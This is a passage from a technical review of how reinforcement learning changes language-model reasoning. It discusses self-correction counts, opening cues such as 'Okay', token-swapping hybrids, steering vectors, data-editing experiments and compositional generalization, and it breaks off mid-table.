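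If accuracy rose by 4.4 points between SCoRe's first and second attempts while 1.4% of problems changed from right to wrong, then 5.8% must have changed from wrong to right. The larger effect of training was that the model spoiled fewer right answers. That is still a useful skill, and trying the problems afresh would be very unlikely to correct four answers for every one it spoiled. But SCoRe prompts the model for the second attempt, so it doesn't show that the model would notice an error unprompted in the middle of a response. To show that revision is worth the extra tokens, SCoRe would also have to beat a vote among independent answers that use as many tokens in total.

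### The gain from forced reconsideration

The same questions apply to the most encouraging result from d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro. They had Qwen2.5-1.5B answer each problem, then answer it again with an added instruction: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right answers to wrong ones.

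A plain second attempt would have produced about equal numbers of changes in each direction, so luck can't explain the overall gain. But the team reports no run with a neutral second prompt, and no comparison with a vote or a longer single response using the same compute. The added instruction both casts doubt on the first answer and asks for step-by-step work, and asking for step-by-step work might be enough to produce the gain. The team tried three other wordings, but all of them suggest that the first answer is wrong, so comparing them can't show whether doubt matters.

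The instruction's effect also varied between models. Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.0 points on a small subset of the data, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 4.2 points on a much larger one, so the instruction isn't a reliable way to bring out self-correction.

The team found larger gains where the model had been uncertain, as measured by its entropy. Accuracy rose by 15.4 points among the most uncertain fifth of the mathematics responses, compared with 5.8 for the rest. Part of this difference would probably appear without any instruction. A response can be uncertain because the problem is hard or because that attempt went badly, and in the second case a fresh attempt will usually go better. Only a neutral second attempt, with responses sorted in the same way, would show how much of the extra gain came from the instruction. Rules that insert "Wait" into an unfinished response need the same control.

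### How reliable are the labels?

All these counts depend on a person, or more often a program, deciding what happened in a response. The simplest method is to search for words. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) uses only two English words, "Wait" and "But", as signs of reflection, though "but" is common in ordinary argument. To find a model's first answer, it looks for the earliest passage that contains the *final* answer. This can measure how much text follows, but it can't reveal a correction, because it skips any different answer that came before.

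d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared their methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B's mathematics responses at a temperature of 0.7. The word search flagged 1.2% of responses, and these were 4.0 points less accurate than the rest. GPT-4o confirmed a shift in only 0.3%, and these were 13.9 points less accurate. The choice of method therefore more than tripled the apparent harm. The paper's main analysis gives yet another shift rate for the same model, task and temperature, 2.2%, which is higher than even the word search found.

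They also tested whether GPT-4o gave the same verdict when they reworded its instructions. It did so about 98.6% of the time, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because nearly every verdict was "no shift". A better measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges each label 2.5% of responses "shift" at random, they will agree on 95.1% of responses. Agreement of 98.6% then gives a kappa of about 0.71. The team reported kappas between 0.66 and 0.77, which is good but far from perfect.

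The check against human readers was much smaller, covering 20 responses. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human annotators on 18 of them, so the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Pairs of annotators agreed with each other only 70% of the time (kappa 0.42), so part of the difficulty is evidently that people disagree about what counts as a change of approach.

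Even a good judge is unreliable when real shifts are rare. Suppose 2% of responses contain a shift, and the judge flags 90% of those but also 1% of the rest. About 35% of the flagged responses would contain no shift. Twenty examples are far too few to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 1% from one of 5%.

The judge, GPT-4o, could also miss shifts because it saw only the first 4,096 characters of a response's reasoning, or roughly 1,000 tokens, and couldn't detect a change of approach after that. The human annotators were instructed not to count small arithmetic fixes, such as repairing a wrong multiplication. A model could therefore correct itself often and still have a low rate of shifts.

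Asking a narrower question makes the labels easier to check. Kang and colleagues asked their marking model only whether a line contained an answer, and used a program to judge whether the answer was correct. But their human check covered only answers the model had marked, so it couldn't reveal answers the model had missed. To estimate how often the model makes each kind of error, marking something that isn't an answer or missing one that is, annotators would need to read whole responses, including ones the model didn't flag, without knowing whether the final answer was right.

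## Replacing a few words of the model's output

Counting reflective passages doesn't show whether a word helps or just tends to appear in responses that were already going well or badly. A researcher can test this by inserting the word, much as Pfungst tested Clever Hans by making the head movement himself. The researcher supplies one or more tokens of the response, lets the model continue with its weights unchanged, and checks whether more answers are right.

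Zhang and colleagues express the result as a recovery rate, the share of the gain from reinforcement learning that an intervention brings back:

R = [pass@1(base with intervention) − pass@1(base)] / [pass@1(trained) − pass@1(base)]

If a base model scores 40%, its trained version 60%, and the base model with a forced first word 50%, the forced word recovers half of the gain from training, so the recovery rate is 50%. A rate above 100% means the intervention beat training, and a negative rate means it lowered the score. The rates of separate interventions don't add up to the whole gain, because two interventions may fix the same failures. An unsuitable prompt that lowers the base model's score also distorts the rate, because anything that gets the model to attempt the question will then seem to recover much of the gain.

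### A period, a blank line and "Okay"

Wang and colleagues looked for a very short opening cue that would make a base model reason well. They chose it without using any correct answers:

1. They searched the base model's likeliest first tokens and kept 20 openings of one or two tokens.
2. The model answered 30 training problems 16 times each after every opening.
3. They selected the opening after which the 16 answers agreed most, meaning that they had the lowest entropy.

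For Olmo-3-7B, the chosen opening was a period with a blank line (a single token), followed by "Okay". These two tokens raised the base model's score on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% after reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, "Alright," raised the score from 72% to 87%, about the same as its trained version. Of 500 openings later tried on Olmo-3-7B, only seven beat the chosen one, by at most 1.1 points.

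Olmo-3-7B begins 28% of its responses this way without any help. Many of the others start badly. Responses that opened with a line break and "Answer" were right only 14% of the time, and those that opened with "Problem" only 1%. The cue therefore works partly by preventing bad openings. Its literal meaning seems to matter less. An automatic prompt optimizer with access to correct answers selected "Let's analyze the problem carefully", which scored only 67%.

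The cue also prompts the model to check its work. Phrases such as "let me double-check" occurred in 97% of responses that began with "Okay" and in 5% of those that began with "To". So with the right first word, this base model nearly always shows one of the behaviors that people credit to reinforcement learning. But the word raises accuracy only when it comes early. Accuracy was 38% without "Okay", about 70% when the team inserted it at the start of the first or second paragraph, and between 23% and 30% when they inserted it at the start of any paragraph from the third to the sixth.

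Some base models may have no such cue. No opening the team tried helped Llama-3.1-8B appreciably, and the best ones added only 2 to 3 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already writes out solutions by itself.

### How training changes the opening

Reinforcement learning raised the probability of the same cues, from 0.14 to 0.65 for Olmo-3-7B's cue and from 0.04 to 0.58 for Qwen3-14B's. When Wang and colleagues gave the base and trained models identical text to continue, the models differed most at the first two tokens and mostly agreed after that.

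The team then had one version of Olmo-3-7B write the opening and the other write the rest. The opening ended two tokens after the first blank line.

| Opening | Rest of the response | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% |
| Base model | Trained model | 43.7% |
| Trained model | Trained model | 75.1% |
| Trained model | Base model | 77.7% |

On this test, changing which model wrote the opening shifted the score by more than 30 points, while changing which model wrote the rest had almost no effect. The 43.7% may understate what the trained model can do, because a base response of one short answer line has no blank line, so the trained model would never take over. The 77.7% doesn't have this problem, and it shows that the base model can finish these solutions as well as the trained one once it has a good start.

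The team trained Olmo-3-32B with one prompt. On MATH-500, the trained model scored 89.7% with that prompt but only 54.3% with a different one. Adding the cue while using the different prompt raised its score to 92.4%, and the untrained model reached 91.5% with the same prompt and cue. Most of the model's improvement on MATH-500 evidently came from learning to start its responses well after one particular prompt.

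### The same number of tokens

The cue also made Olmo-3-7B's responses longer, from an average of about 4,800 tokens to 6,700, so the extra text might have caused the improvement. Wang and colleagues tested this with other openings that lengthen responses. With some of them, responses were about twice as long as with the cue, but accuracy was lower than with no cue at all. Ten randomly chosen openings also made responses longer, but accuracy stayed between 27% and 47%.

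They then cut off all responses at the same number of tokens and scored them again. The cued model was ahead at every limit from 1,000 tokens upward and reached the trained model's accuracy with about half the trained model's limit, so length alone does not explain the result. Tight limits penalize longer responses, so this comparison was, if anything, unfavorable to the cued model. The extra tokens wouldn't have helped the uncued model much either, since 6,700 tokens are enough for only about 1.4 of its usual attempts.

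### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

Zhang and colleagues intervened throughout the response and used harder problems, the 120 from AIME 2022 to 2025. They built a hybrid of Qwen3-4B-Base and its trained version that works one token at a time:

1. Both models read the text so far, and the software finds each model's most likely next token.
2. If the two tokens are the same, the base model samples the next token as usual.
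3. If they differ, the software inserts the trained model's token.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026) had already replaced some tokens in the base model's responses with the trained model's, and vice versa. Zhang and colleagues used this method to measure how much of the gain came from the opening and how much from the rest of the response. Every hybrid response began with "Alright", so they could compare the hybrid with a base model given only that word.

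| Condition | Accuracy | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's own top token wherever the models disagree | 14.74% | 51% |
| Hybrid, with the trained model's top token wherever they disagree | 18.44% | 91% |
| Trained model | 19.32% | 100% |

The table is strong evidence against the idea that training only changes the opening. With the same first word, borrowing later tokens added 5.2 points (95% interval 3.1 to 7.6). The hybrid also stops sampling at random wherever the models disagree, which might have helped by itself. The third row controls for this and shows that it helped a little, but most of the later gain came from using the trained model's choices. The team didn't test the later tokens without "Alright", so some of the gain from those tokens may depend on that opening.

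Only about 4% of the hybrid's tokens came from the trained model, but that figure understates the intervention. An average response contained roughly 250 of these tokens, and each became part of the text that the base model continued. The hybrid's responses averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the base model's 3,248. The trained model also had to process the entire response to determine where to insert its tokens.

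### Forcing the model to write "Wait"

The trained model writes "Wait" far more often than the base model, so the borrowed tokens may help by making the model reconsider. One problem is to count the integer pairs (x, y) between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The solutions form two families, with 51 and 67 pairs. The base model was wrong in all 16 tries, twice because it added the two counts and gave 118. In one hybrid response, the base model's most likely next token after "118" was a heading mark, but the software inserted "Wait" instead. The base model then wrote most of a check for overlap between the families, which found that both contain (0, 0), and the response gave the correct answer, 117.

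To test whether such words are enough, Zhang and colleagues inserted them by fixed rules, without consulting the trained model. One rule forced "Wait" whenever the base model was about to start a heading right after a formula, and accuracy fell from 10.00% to 4.48%. Another forced "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens, and accuracy fell to 6.25%. All 282 responses in which this second rule forced the word six or more times were wrong, although the trained model uses it nearly that often on average. Those responses may already have been going wrong, so the overall drop is better evidence. When the team made "Re", as in "Re-examining", more likely without forcing it, accuracy was about 8.5%, which is within the normal variation between runs.

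More reflective words therefore don't reproduce the benefit of training. Most of the borrowed tokens weren't reflective. The team sorted 9,099 borrowed tokens from 38 correct hybrid responses to problems the base model had failed in all 16 tries. About three quarters were ordinary changes of wording, and under 3% were opening words, pauses such as "Wait", or the prefix "Re".

This counts against the view that reflective words account for the whole gain, but it doesn't show how much they contribute. The example suggests that one well-placed "Wait" may matter more than many paraphrases, and the fixed rules placed the word badly. Zhang and colleagues propose keeping only the reflective tokens, at the positions where the trained model would put them, and comparing this with a rule that inserts them equally often. The opposite test, keeping every borrowed token except the reflective ones, would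 be just as informative.

Even a well-founded doubt may not lead to a correction. On a geometry problem that no version solved, a hybrid response assumed that the diagonals of a rhombus lay along the axes. A borrowed "Wait" then led it to question whether they had to, and they didn't. The response kept the assumption and gave the wrong answer.

### Why one word did so much in one study and less in the other

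Wang and colleagues recovered the whole gain with a fixed opening, and Zhang and colleagues recovered about a third. Much of the difference comes from the difficulty of the problems. Wang's team also tested Olmo-3-7B on harder sets, and the same opening recovered a smaller share of the gain as the problems got harder.

| Test | Base | Base with cue | Trained | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
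| MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% | 109% |
| AMC 2023 | 30.9% | 59.5% | 66.2% | 81% |
| OlympiadBench | 24.7% | 36.5% | 41.6% | 70% |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8% | 22.7% | 30.0% | 60% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% | 49% |

Difficulty isn't the only factor, because Qwen3-14B with its cue scored 30.0% on AIME 2024 and its trained version only 26.6%. That version was trained for only 300 steps with 512 responses each, while Zhang's team trained for 460 steps with 1,024 responses each, or about three times as many responses in total. A model may learn early in training how to start a response well, and improve its later choices in the response more slowly. Repeating the swap of openings on AIME problems at several checkpoints would test this.

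The teams also chose their openings differently, with Wang's team searching for the best one and Zhang's using the trained model's usual one. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the model Zhang's team used, Wang's search selected "To determine" or "To", depending on the prompt, and "Alright" wasn't among the 20 candidates. A better opening might therefore recover more than 35% of the gain on these AIME problems. But some of that 35% may have little to do with reasoning. In 43% of hybrid responses, "Alright" replaced the word "Assistant", which suggests that the base model was continuing the chat format instead of answering.

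### What the hybrid solves in 256 attempts

With many attempts per problem, the hybrid pulled ahead of both models it came from, scoring 67.5% at 256 attempts, about six points above each. The 95% interval for its lead runs from 0.8 to 11.0 points over the trained model and from −0.3 to 10.7 over the base model, so the lead over the base model may be due to chance. Qwen3-8B showed a similar pattern, with 72.5% for the hybrid, 68.3% for the base model and 66.8% for the trained one.

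Zhang and colleagues tested whether alternating between the two models would do as well as the hybrid. They had the trained model write 92% of the responses and the base model 8%, which matched the hybrid's accuracy on a single try. But in 256 tries, this mixture solved only 61.5% of the problems. The hybrid probably benefits from keeping more of the base model's variety. In sixteen responses to a problem, the base model averaged 15.6 different openings, the hybrid 9.7 and the trained model 3.2.

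This suggests that the trained model's choices are useful in more places than its own narrow range of responses shows, but it doesn't prove that training created a new ability. The hybrid is a third system that needs both models at every token, and 256 failures by the base model wouldn't show that it could never solve the problem. Variety also gives a system more chances to hit a right answer by luck, which could explain part of the hybrid's lead over the trained model, but not a lead over the base model, whose answers are even more varied.

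Both models failed eight problems in all 16 tries, while the hybrid solved each at least once. These problems looked like the best candidates for something new, but the team had picked them because the hybrid had solved them. Its accuracy on them fell from 9.4% in the original 16 tries to 3.6% in the larger run.

A more direct test is to find the smallest set of borrowed tokens that turns a failed solution into a correct one, then check how likely the base model was to write each of them. If the base model would write all of them once in a few hundred tries, training mainly made them reliable. If it would need billions of tries, it would practically never find the solution on its own.

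### Steering the model from inside

Researchers can also change a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it reads and writes each token. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild trained models from their base models this way in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*.

They first sorted sentences from a trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 groups with similar activations, which roughly correspond to operations such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each group, they fitted a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that pushes the base model toward that operation when added to its activations. The base model then wrote the response. Wherever its most likely next token differed from the trained model's, they added a steering vector chosen using the trained model's activations.

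In four models trained by reinforcement learning, steering only about 5% to 12% of the tokens recovered an average of 76% of the gain on three sets of mathematics problems. In four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, steering recovered an average of about 8%, or 11% when a fifth model that had both kinds of training is included. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model *when* to use skills it already has, while distillation adds new ones.

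The controls are good. With random vectors in place of the fitted ones, the base model did worse than with no steering at all. Choosing a random group at each point cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Steering also recovered little of the gain in distilled models, which shows that the method doesn't recover just any gain. In one comparison where both models started from Qwen2.5-32B, steering recovered 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH-500 and 15% of the gain from distillation.

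But the small models raise the 76% average considerably. On MATH-500, recovery was 95% and 83% for the two smallest models and only 50% and 60% for the two largest, so much of the larger models' gain remains unexplained.

The evidence that the skills already existed is also weaker than the numbers make it look, because the team fitted each vector to make the base model predict the *trained* model's next token. The team is right that a dozen vectors can't store the answers to hundreds of problems, but the vectors could still carry over something about how the trained model works. A stricter test would derive the vectors from the base model alone, for example by comparing its activations when it checks a result and when it doesn't, and use the trained model only to choose when to apply them. If recovery stayed high, that would show the skills existed before training.

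Zhang and colleagues also found that the base model's uncertainty already indicates where training will change its output most. A simple classifier that used only the base model's probabilities ranked one of the most-changed positions above a position outside that group about 97% of the time. The base model thus has good information about when a decision is due, but it lacks the right choice at that point, which may be to check, to continue or to pick a different number.

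### Features that appear during training

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) concludes the opposite, that reinforcement learning builds some reasoning behaviors from scratch. The evidence is 13 features, which are patterns of activation that a separate network learned to identify in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The researchers scored each feature by how strongly and selectively it responds to words associated with reasoning. All 13 features scored near zero early in training and rose steadily. One responds to the phrase that introduces a boxed final answer, another to "we can write", and a third to verbs such as "test" and "using".

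The researchers trained the feature-finding network on the final model, so it was bound to describe that model best. They then followed the features from step 2 to step 58 without including the base model, though two steps of training can't have changed the model much. They also had 24,576 features to choose from. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of drifting upward in this way, about 25 would have done so, although the steadiness of the rises makes pure chance less likely.

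A feature may also be present despite a low score. The base model may respond to "we can write" in the same way but rarely produce the phrase, or the feature may be active on other words too. At least one of the 13 looks more like a formatting habit than a form of reasoning, and Qwen base models already box most of their answers to math problems.

Researchers should first check whether the base and trained models respond differently to the same fixed text. They could then remove each feature from the trained model to see whether accuracy falls, and add it to the base model to see whether accuracy rises. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* reports neither the removal test nor the addition test for these 13 features, so it is unknown whether they contribute to the gain. Training with random rewards would show whether the features depend on rewarding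 correct answers.

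## Controlling what the model learned beforehand

Tests on a finished model can show that a word or a pattern of activation matters, but not how it came to matter. As in the pigeon experiments, researchers can find out by changing what a model learns before reinforcement learning, keeping everything else the same, and seeing which behaviors appear. They have done this with language models by editing part of the training text, adding a brief round of training on examples, or training small models from scratch on text they chose.

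### Turning "chicken" into a reasoning cue

Wang and colleagues, who had nearly doubled Olmo-3-7B's accuracy with the opening "Okay", suspected that the word owed its effect to mid-training, a late stage of text-prediction training on selected data. In Olmo's mid-training data, "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples. Olmo's developers had released the data, the recipe and checkpoints from during training, so the team could repeat this stage with edited text. They started three runs from the same checkpoint, with the same settings and the same order of data, and gave each about 10 billion tokens:

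1. The first run used the original text.
2. For the second, the team replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout.
3. For the third, they kept that change and added another. In documents made up of short questions and answers, they replaced the label "Question:" at the start of a paragraph with "Okay,".

When responses began with "Chicken", the model from the first run scored 2.4% on MATH-500 and the model from the second scored 37.2%. On grade-school word problems, they scored 2.2% and 60.6%. The first model tended to continue "Chicken" with "Little" or "McN", and in one case it made up a problem about chicken nuggets instead of solving the one in the prompt. The second model continued with a comma and "let" or "so", then solved the problem. In other contexts, it still used "chicken" to mean a bird or a food.

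The runs differed by a single word, so this is very good evidence that the cue's effect comes from what followed it in the training text and not from its meaning. The same was true of an instruction. After the team replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the mid-training text, the prompt "Think duck duck goose" gave 17% accuracy, up from 6%, and "Think step by step" gave 15%. But the text that followed "okay" and "chicken" was real worked reasoning, and the edit changed only the word that triggered it.

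The second run had removed "okay" from the mid-training text, yet the opening "Okay" still gave 38.3% accuracy. This happened because a model learns both when to write a word and what to write after it, and deleting the word almost eliminated only the first. The probability that the model would write "Okay" after the prompt and a blank line fell from 0.15 to about 0.0000005. But the cue had already improved accuracy before mid-training, so the model had probably learned what follows "Okay" from earlier text, and nothing in the edited text contradicted that. After the third run, whose text did contradict it, the opening "Okay" made the model write a new question, and accuracy fell to 0.2%.

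Filtering a behavior out of the last stage of training can hide it without removing it, so a pre-test may not show that the behavior was absent before reinforcement learning. In a pre-test of the model from the second run, "Okay" would have appeared about once in two million of these openings, although everything it triggers was intact.

Wang and colleagues tried similar edits on SmolLM3-3B, but the effect may be unusually strong in both models because they were trained on many synthetic reasoning examples that start alike. The edits also apply only to mid-training. Reinforcement learning on the model from the second run would show whether the reward favors "Chicken" as readily as it favored "Okay" in the original.

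### Teaching Llama to backtrack first

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) changed what a model had learned and then applied reinforcement learning in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They started from a difference between two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Both began with low scores on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. After 250 steps of identical training with PPO, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama solved 30%.

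The team used GPT-4o-mini to check the responses for four behaviors: verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining (working back from the target).

Qwen showed all four behaviors far more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning. To test whether this explained the difference in their results, the team primed Llama by briefly training it to imitate Countdown solutions. Claude-3.5-Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote these solutions to show chosen behaviors. One set showed all four, and the others showed backtracking alone or with one other behavior. After priming with these sets, the same reinforcement learning brought Llama level with Qwen or above it.

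Two controls rule out the extra length as the cause. The team primed Llama with empty reasoning in one and with placeholder text as long as the real examples in the other. Llama ended at about 30% to 35% in both, close to its score without priming.

In another test, the team kept only examples that showed the behaviors but reached a wrong answer. Llama did just as well after reinforcement learning as it had with correct examples. The examples didn't need correct answers because even a failed Countdown attempt shows how to try a combination, reject it and try another, and reinforcement learning later rewards the searches that succeed.

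When Llama was primed with all four behaviors, reinforcement learning also made it backtrack and verify more, but use subgoals and backward chaining less. So training selected the behaviors that helped in this game from those the priming had made available.

Gandhi and colleagues conclude that such behaviors are necessary for a model to benefit from longer reasoning, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. Every behavioral set they used included backtracking, so the experiment can't show whether verification or subgoals alone would have been enough. Later in training, Qwen also stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and simply tried combinations until one worked, so a count of verbal checks would have fallen while the model was still searching.

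Countdown examples might help only with Countdown, so the team also tried more general text. They sorted documents from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, into one set rich in the four behaviors and another with almost none of them. A larger Qwen model rewrote both sets in the same question-and-answer format, and Llama trained on 8.3 million tokens from one set or the other. After reinforcement learning on Countdown, the Llama trained on the rich set matched the smaller Qwen model, while the other Llama improved little.

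Liu and colleagues found that extra pretraining on mathematics raised the level that Llama-3.2-3B could reach through reinforcement learning. Mathematical text teaches facts and methods as well as habits of checking, and any of these could have helped. Gandhi and colleagues' comparison is more specific, because both of their datasets contained mathematics and differed mostly in the habits they taught.

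### Models with a fully known past

Llama's developers have not released its original training text, so even a primed Llama's training history is largely unknown. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training their own models from scratch, with 150 million or 1 billion weights. They trained almost all of these models on general mathematical text plus some mixture of three collections of solved problems. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions in two different styles of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in ordinary sentences, so the team could tell which collection a response resembled. They then trained the models with PPO on grade-school problems.

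A small model pretrained on all three collections switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's style within one pass through the training questions, and its accuracy rose most during that pass. By the end of training, its pass@64 had fallen slightly, as in many of the repeated-sampling studies.

The style that took over depended on the data mixture and the model's size, and it wasn't always the most common or the most accurate.

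| Model and collections | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million weights, TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | 62% in OpenMathInstruct1's style, 28% in TinyGSM's | TinyGSM's style |
| 150 million weights, TinyGSM and eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | Similar shares, TinyGSM's style more accurate | OpenMathInstruct1's style, with lower final accuracy |
| 1 billion weights, all three collections | Sentences rarest, TinyGSM's style more accurate | Sentences |

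Before reinforcement learning, the larger model had been trained on millions of solutions with the reasoning written in plain sentences. During reinforcement learning, this style went from the rarest in the model's responses to the dominant one. Someone who saw only the responses could easily have concluded that reinforcement learning had created it.

Choosing a style doesn't account for all of the improvement. A model that had read only TinyGSM, and so had only one style, also improved, though some of that improvement came with more consistent formatting. The billion-weight models also did better on MATH-500, although the reinforcement learning had used only grade-school problems. For the model with all three collections, pass@1 rose from 33.4% to 43.8%, and the accuracy of the most common answer among 64 rose from 48.6% to 54.6%. The second figure would have stayed about the same if training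 had only made each problem's most common answer more common, so training changed which answer was most common on some problems. However, the billion-weight models had already read synthetic problems resembling the ones in MATH, and their pass@1 on the AIME improved little or not at all.

### Composing functions the model already knows

Experiments with priming and known mixtures show how strongly earlier training shapes the outcome, but they weren't designed to test whether reinforcement learning can build something earlier training left out. In studies of composition, researchers test this directly by teaching a model separate operations, holding out problems that combine them, and checking whether it can solve those problems after reinforcement learning.

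For *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by reordering or filtering its characters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each function does through rejection fine-tuning, in which a model learns by ordinary text prediction from its own correct answers. They showed the model the definitions, collected its correct solutions, and trained it on those solutions with the definitions removed.

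In the second stage, the model saw only the functions' names. The team divided the functions into two groups, trained the model on one, and tested it on combinations from the other. They compared three kinds of training from the same starting point.

| Second stage | Two functions, func_a(func_b(x)) | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
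| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs also raised accuracy on four nested functions from 1% to 15%, and improved it somewhat on five. The model had never trained on the combinations in the test, or on any combination of more than two functions.

The model in the first row got single functions right about 90% of the time. If it had applied them one after another with the same reliability, it would have solved about 0.9² = 81% of the pairs and 0.9³ = 73% of the triples. Its actual results were far lower, so the main obstacle must have been combining the functions rather than unreliable single steps. Yuan and colleagues' error analysis is consistent with this. After training on pairs, errors such as ignoring one of the functions became much rarer, and 55% of the remaining failures were mistakes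 about a single function.

The experiment doesn't exclude a simpler explanation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had presumably read a great deal of code with nested function calls. The first stage trained it only on single functions, which may have suppressed an existing ability to handle nested ones, just as an unsuitable prompt template suppressed Qwen's ability in mathematics. To check, researchers could give the original model the definitions and test it on pairs and triples. If it did well, reinforcement learning would have restored the ability.

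### Whether supervised training does as well

Yuan and colleagues cite the second row of their table as evidence that reinforcement learning is a key ingredient, because rejection fine-tuning on the same problems achieved much less. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar contrast in a small model that had learned individual rules for rewriting symbols. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that it had rarely solved before, even with many more samples. Rejection fine-tuning also helped at first, but its gains leveled off.

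But rejection fine-tuning is a fairly weak kind of supervised training. It trains on the model's own successes, so it can't provide better solutions than the model already writes. It also discards the model's failures, while GRPO makes them less likely. Supervised training on good worked examples can teach composition very well. In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023), a small model learned from step-by-step examples of 30 to 100 combinations of five functions, then handled 3,125 combinations almost perfectly, nearly all of them new. A model that had seen only single functions failed, as in Yuan and colleagues' first row. These results suggest that practice in combining functions matters more than whether the practice is rewarded.

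Other experiments also found that learning individual skills wasn't enough for models to combine them reliably. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills after reinforcement learning, but mostly failed on problems that needed two skills together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, while training on individual skills improved performance on combined tasks much less reliably.

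*Select and Improve* (2026) disagrees with Yuan and colleagues more directly. Its models learned separate operations in a finite field (a number system with finitely many elements) and were then trained with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems. Although the models had already learned every operation, they improved only if their earlier supervised training had also included chains of two.

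The difficulty of the practice problems could explain the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues' model practiced on two-part problems, which it sometimes solved. A model that has never chained anything may solve no three-part problems, leaving no successes to reinforce. Training the *Select and Improve* models on two-part problems first would test this.

### Two ways to reach longer problems

Wang and colleagues found in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that training on single steps can be enough for models to solve longer problems. Their models practiced single operations in four algebraic systems. In one of these, letters stand for numbers from 0 to 25, and combining ACZ with BBC gives BDB. The team kept all longer problems out of training. Before training, the models had failed some of these longer problems in all 128 tries. After training, they solved an average of 22.6% of those problems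 at least once in eight tries, with a mean success rate of 60% on the ones they solved.

The proposed mechanism is that gains on separate steps multiply. Raising a model's success rate from 30% to 70% on each of five steps raises its chance of solving the whole problem from 0.24% to 17%. At 0.24%, a model has a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row, so the problem can look impossible before training and fairly easy afterward.

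Single steps sufficed here but not in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, probably because these models already knew how to work through a chain of operations in order and were only making too many mistakes along the way. Llama and Gemma models also got worse at some single operations they had previously mastered, while Qwen models lost much less. The team compared the trained models only with their starting versions. If the improvement comes entirely from multiplying the higher success rates of individual steps, supervised training that made the steps equally reliable should work just as well.

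Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled everything their models learned before reinforcement learning. They trained models with 100 million weights from scratch on generated word problems that took two to ten arithmetic operations, then used GRPO to train them on problems from different ranges of difficulty. A response counted as correct only if every step was right, so lucky answers couldn't inflate the scores.

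On problems with two to ten operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, which was already close to its maximum. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model occasionally solved, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, both in that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the model had almost never solved. Training on much easier or much harder problems didn't have this effect. Zhang and colleagues argue that this reconciles the opposing results on pass@k, since standard mathematics tests mostly cover material that base models were already trained on. This explanation would also fit ProRL, whose gains were mostly outside mathematics.

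The researchers also varied how much of a model's earlier training text was about a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. That text included only the simplest problems in the second setting, with two operations each. Reinforcement learning then covered problems of up to 20 operations in both settings. It failed in the second setting when that setting made up 0.1% of the earlier text or less, but at 1% it succeeded even on the longest problems. So the earlier text had to contain the parts of the difficult solutions, but not the solutions themselves. In a training set of 10 billion tokens, 1% is about 100 million tokens.

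The closest this work comes to a supervised comparison is a run with mid-training. The team used part of a fixed computing budget for text prediction on problems at the edge of the model's ability, and the rest for reinforcement learning. This combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. The result shows that the two kinds of training work well together, but not how far text prediction would have got with the whole budget.

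### Is a new combination a new ability?

Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a reasoning strategy that lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before by systematically combining what it can already do. This fits ordinary usage. A child who can add and knows the multiplication tables can't yet do long multiplication, and we would ordinarily call learning it gaining a new skill.

The opposite answer is that the model already had the abilities it needed, and training only made it reliable enough to finish the problem. On this view, if a solution appears once in 400 tries before training and once in six afterward, training has only made the same solution more frequent.

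The disagreement is partly about words, but the two views also lead to different predictions.

| | Combining is an ability of its own | Training only makes the parts reliable |
|---|---|---|
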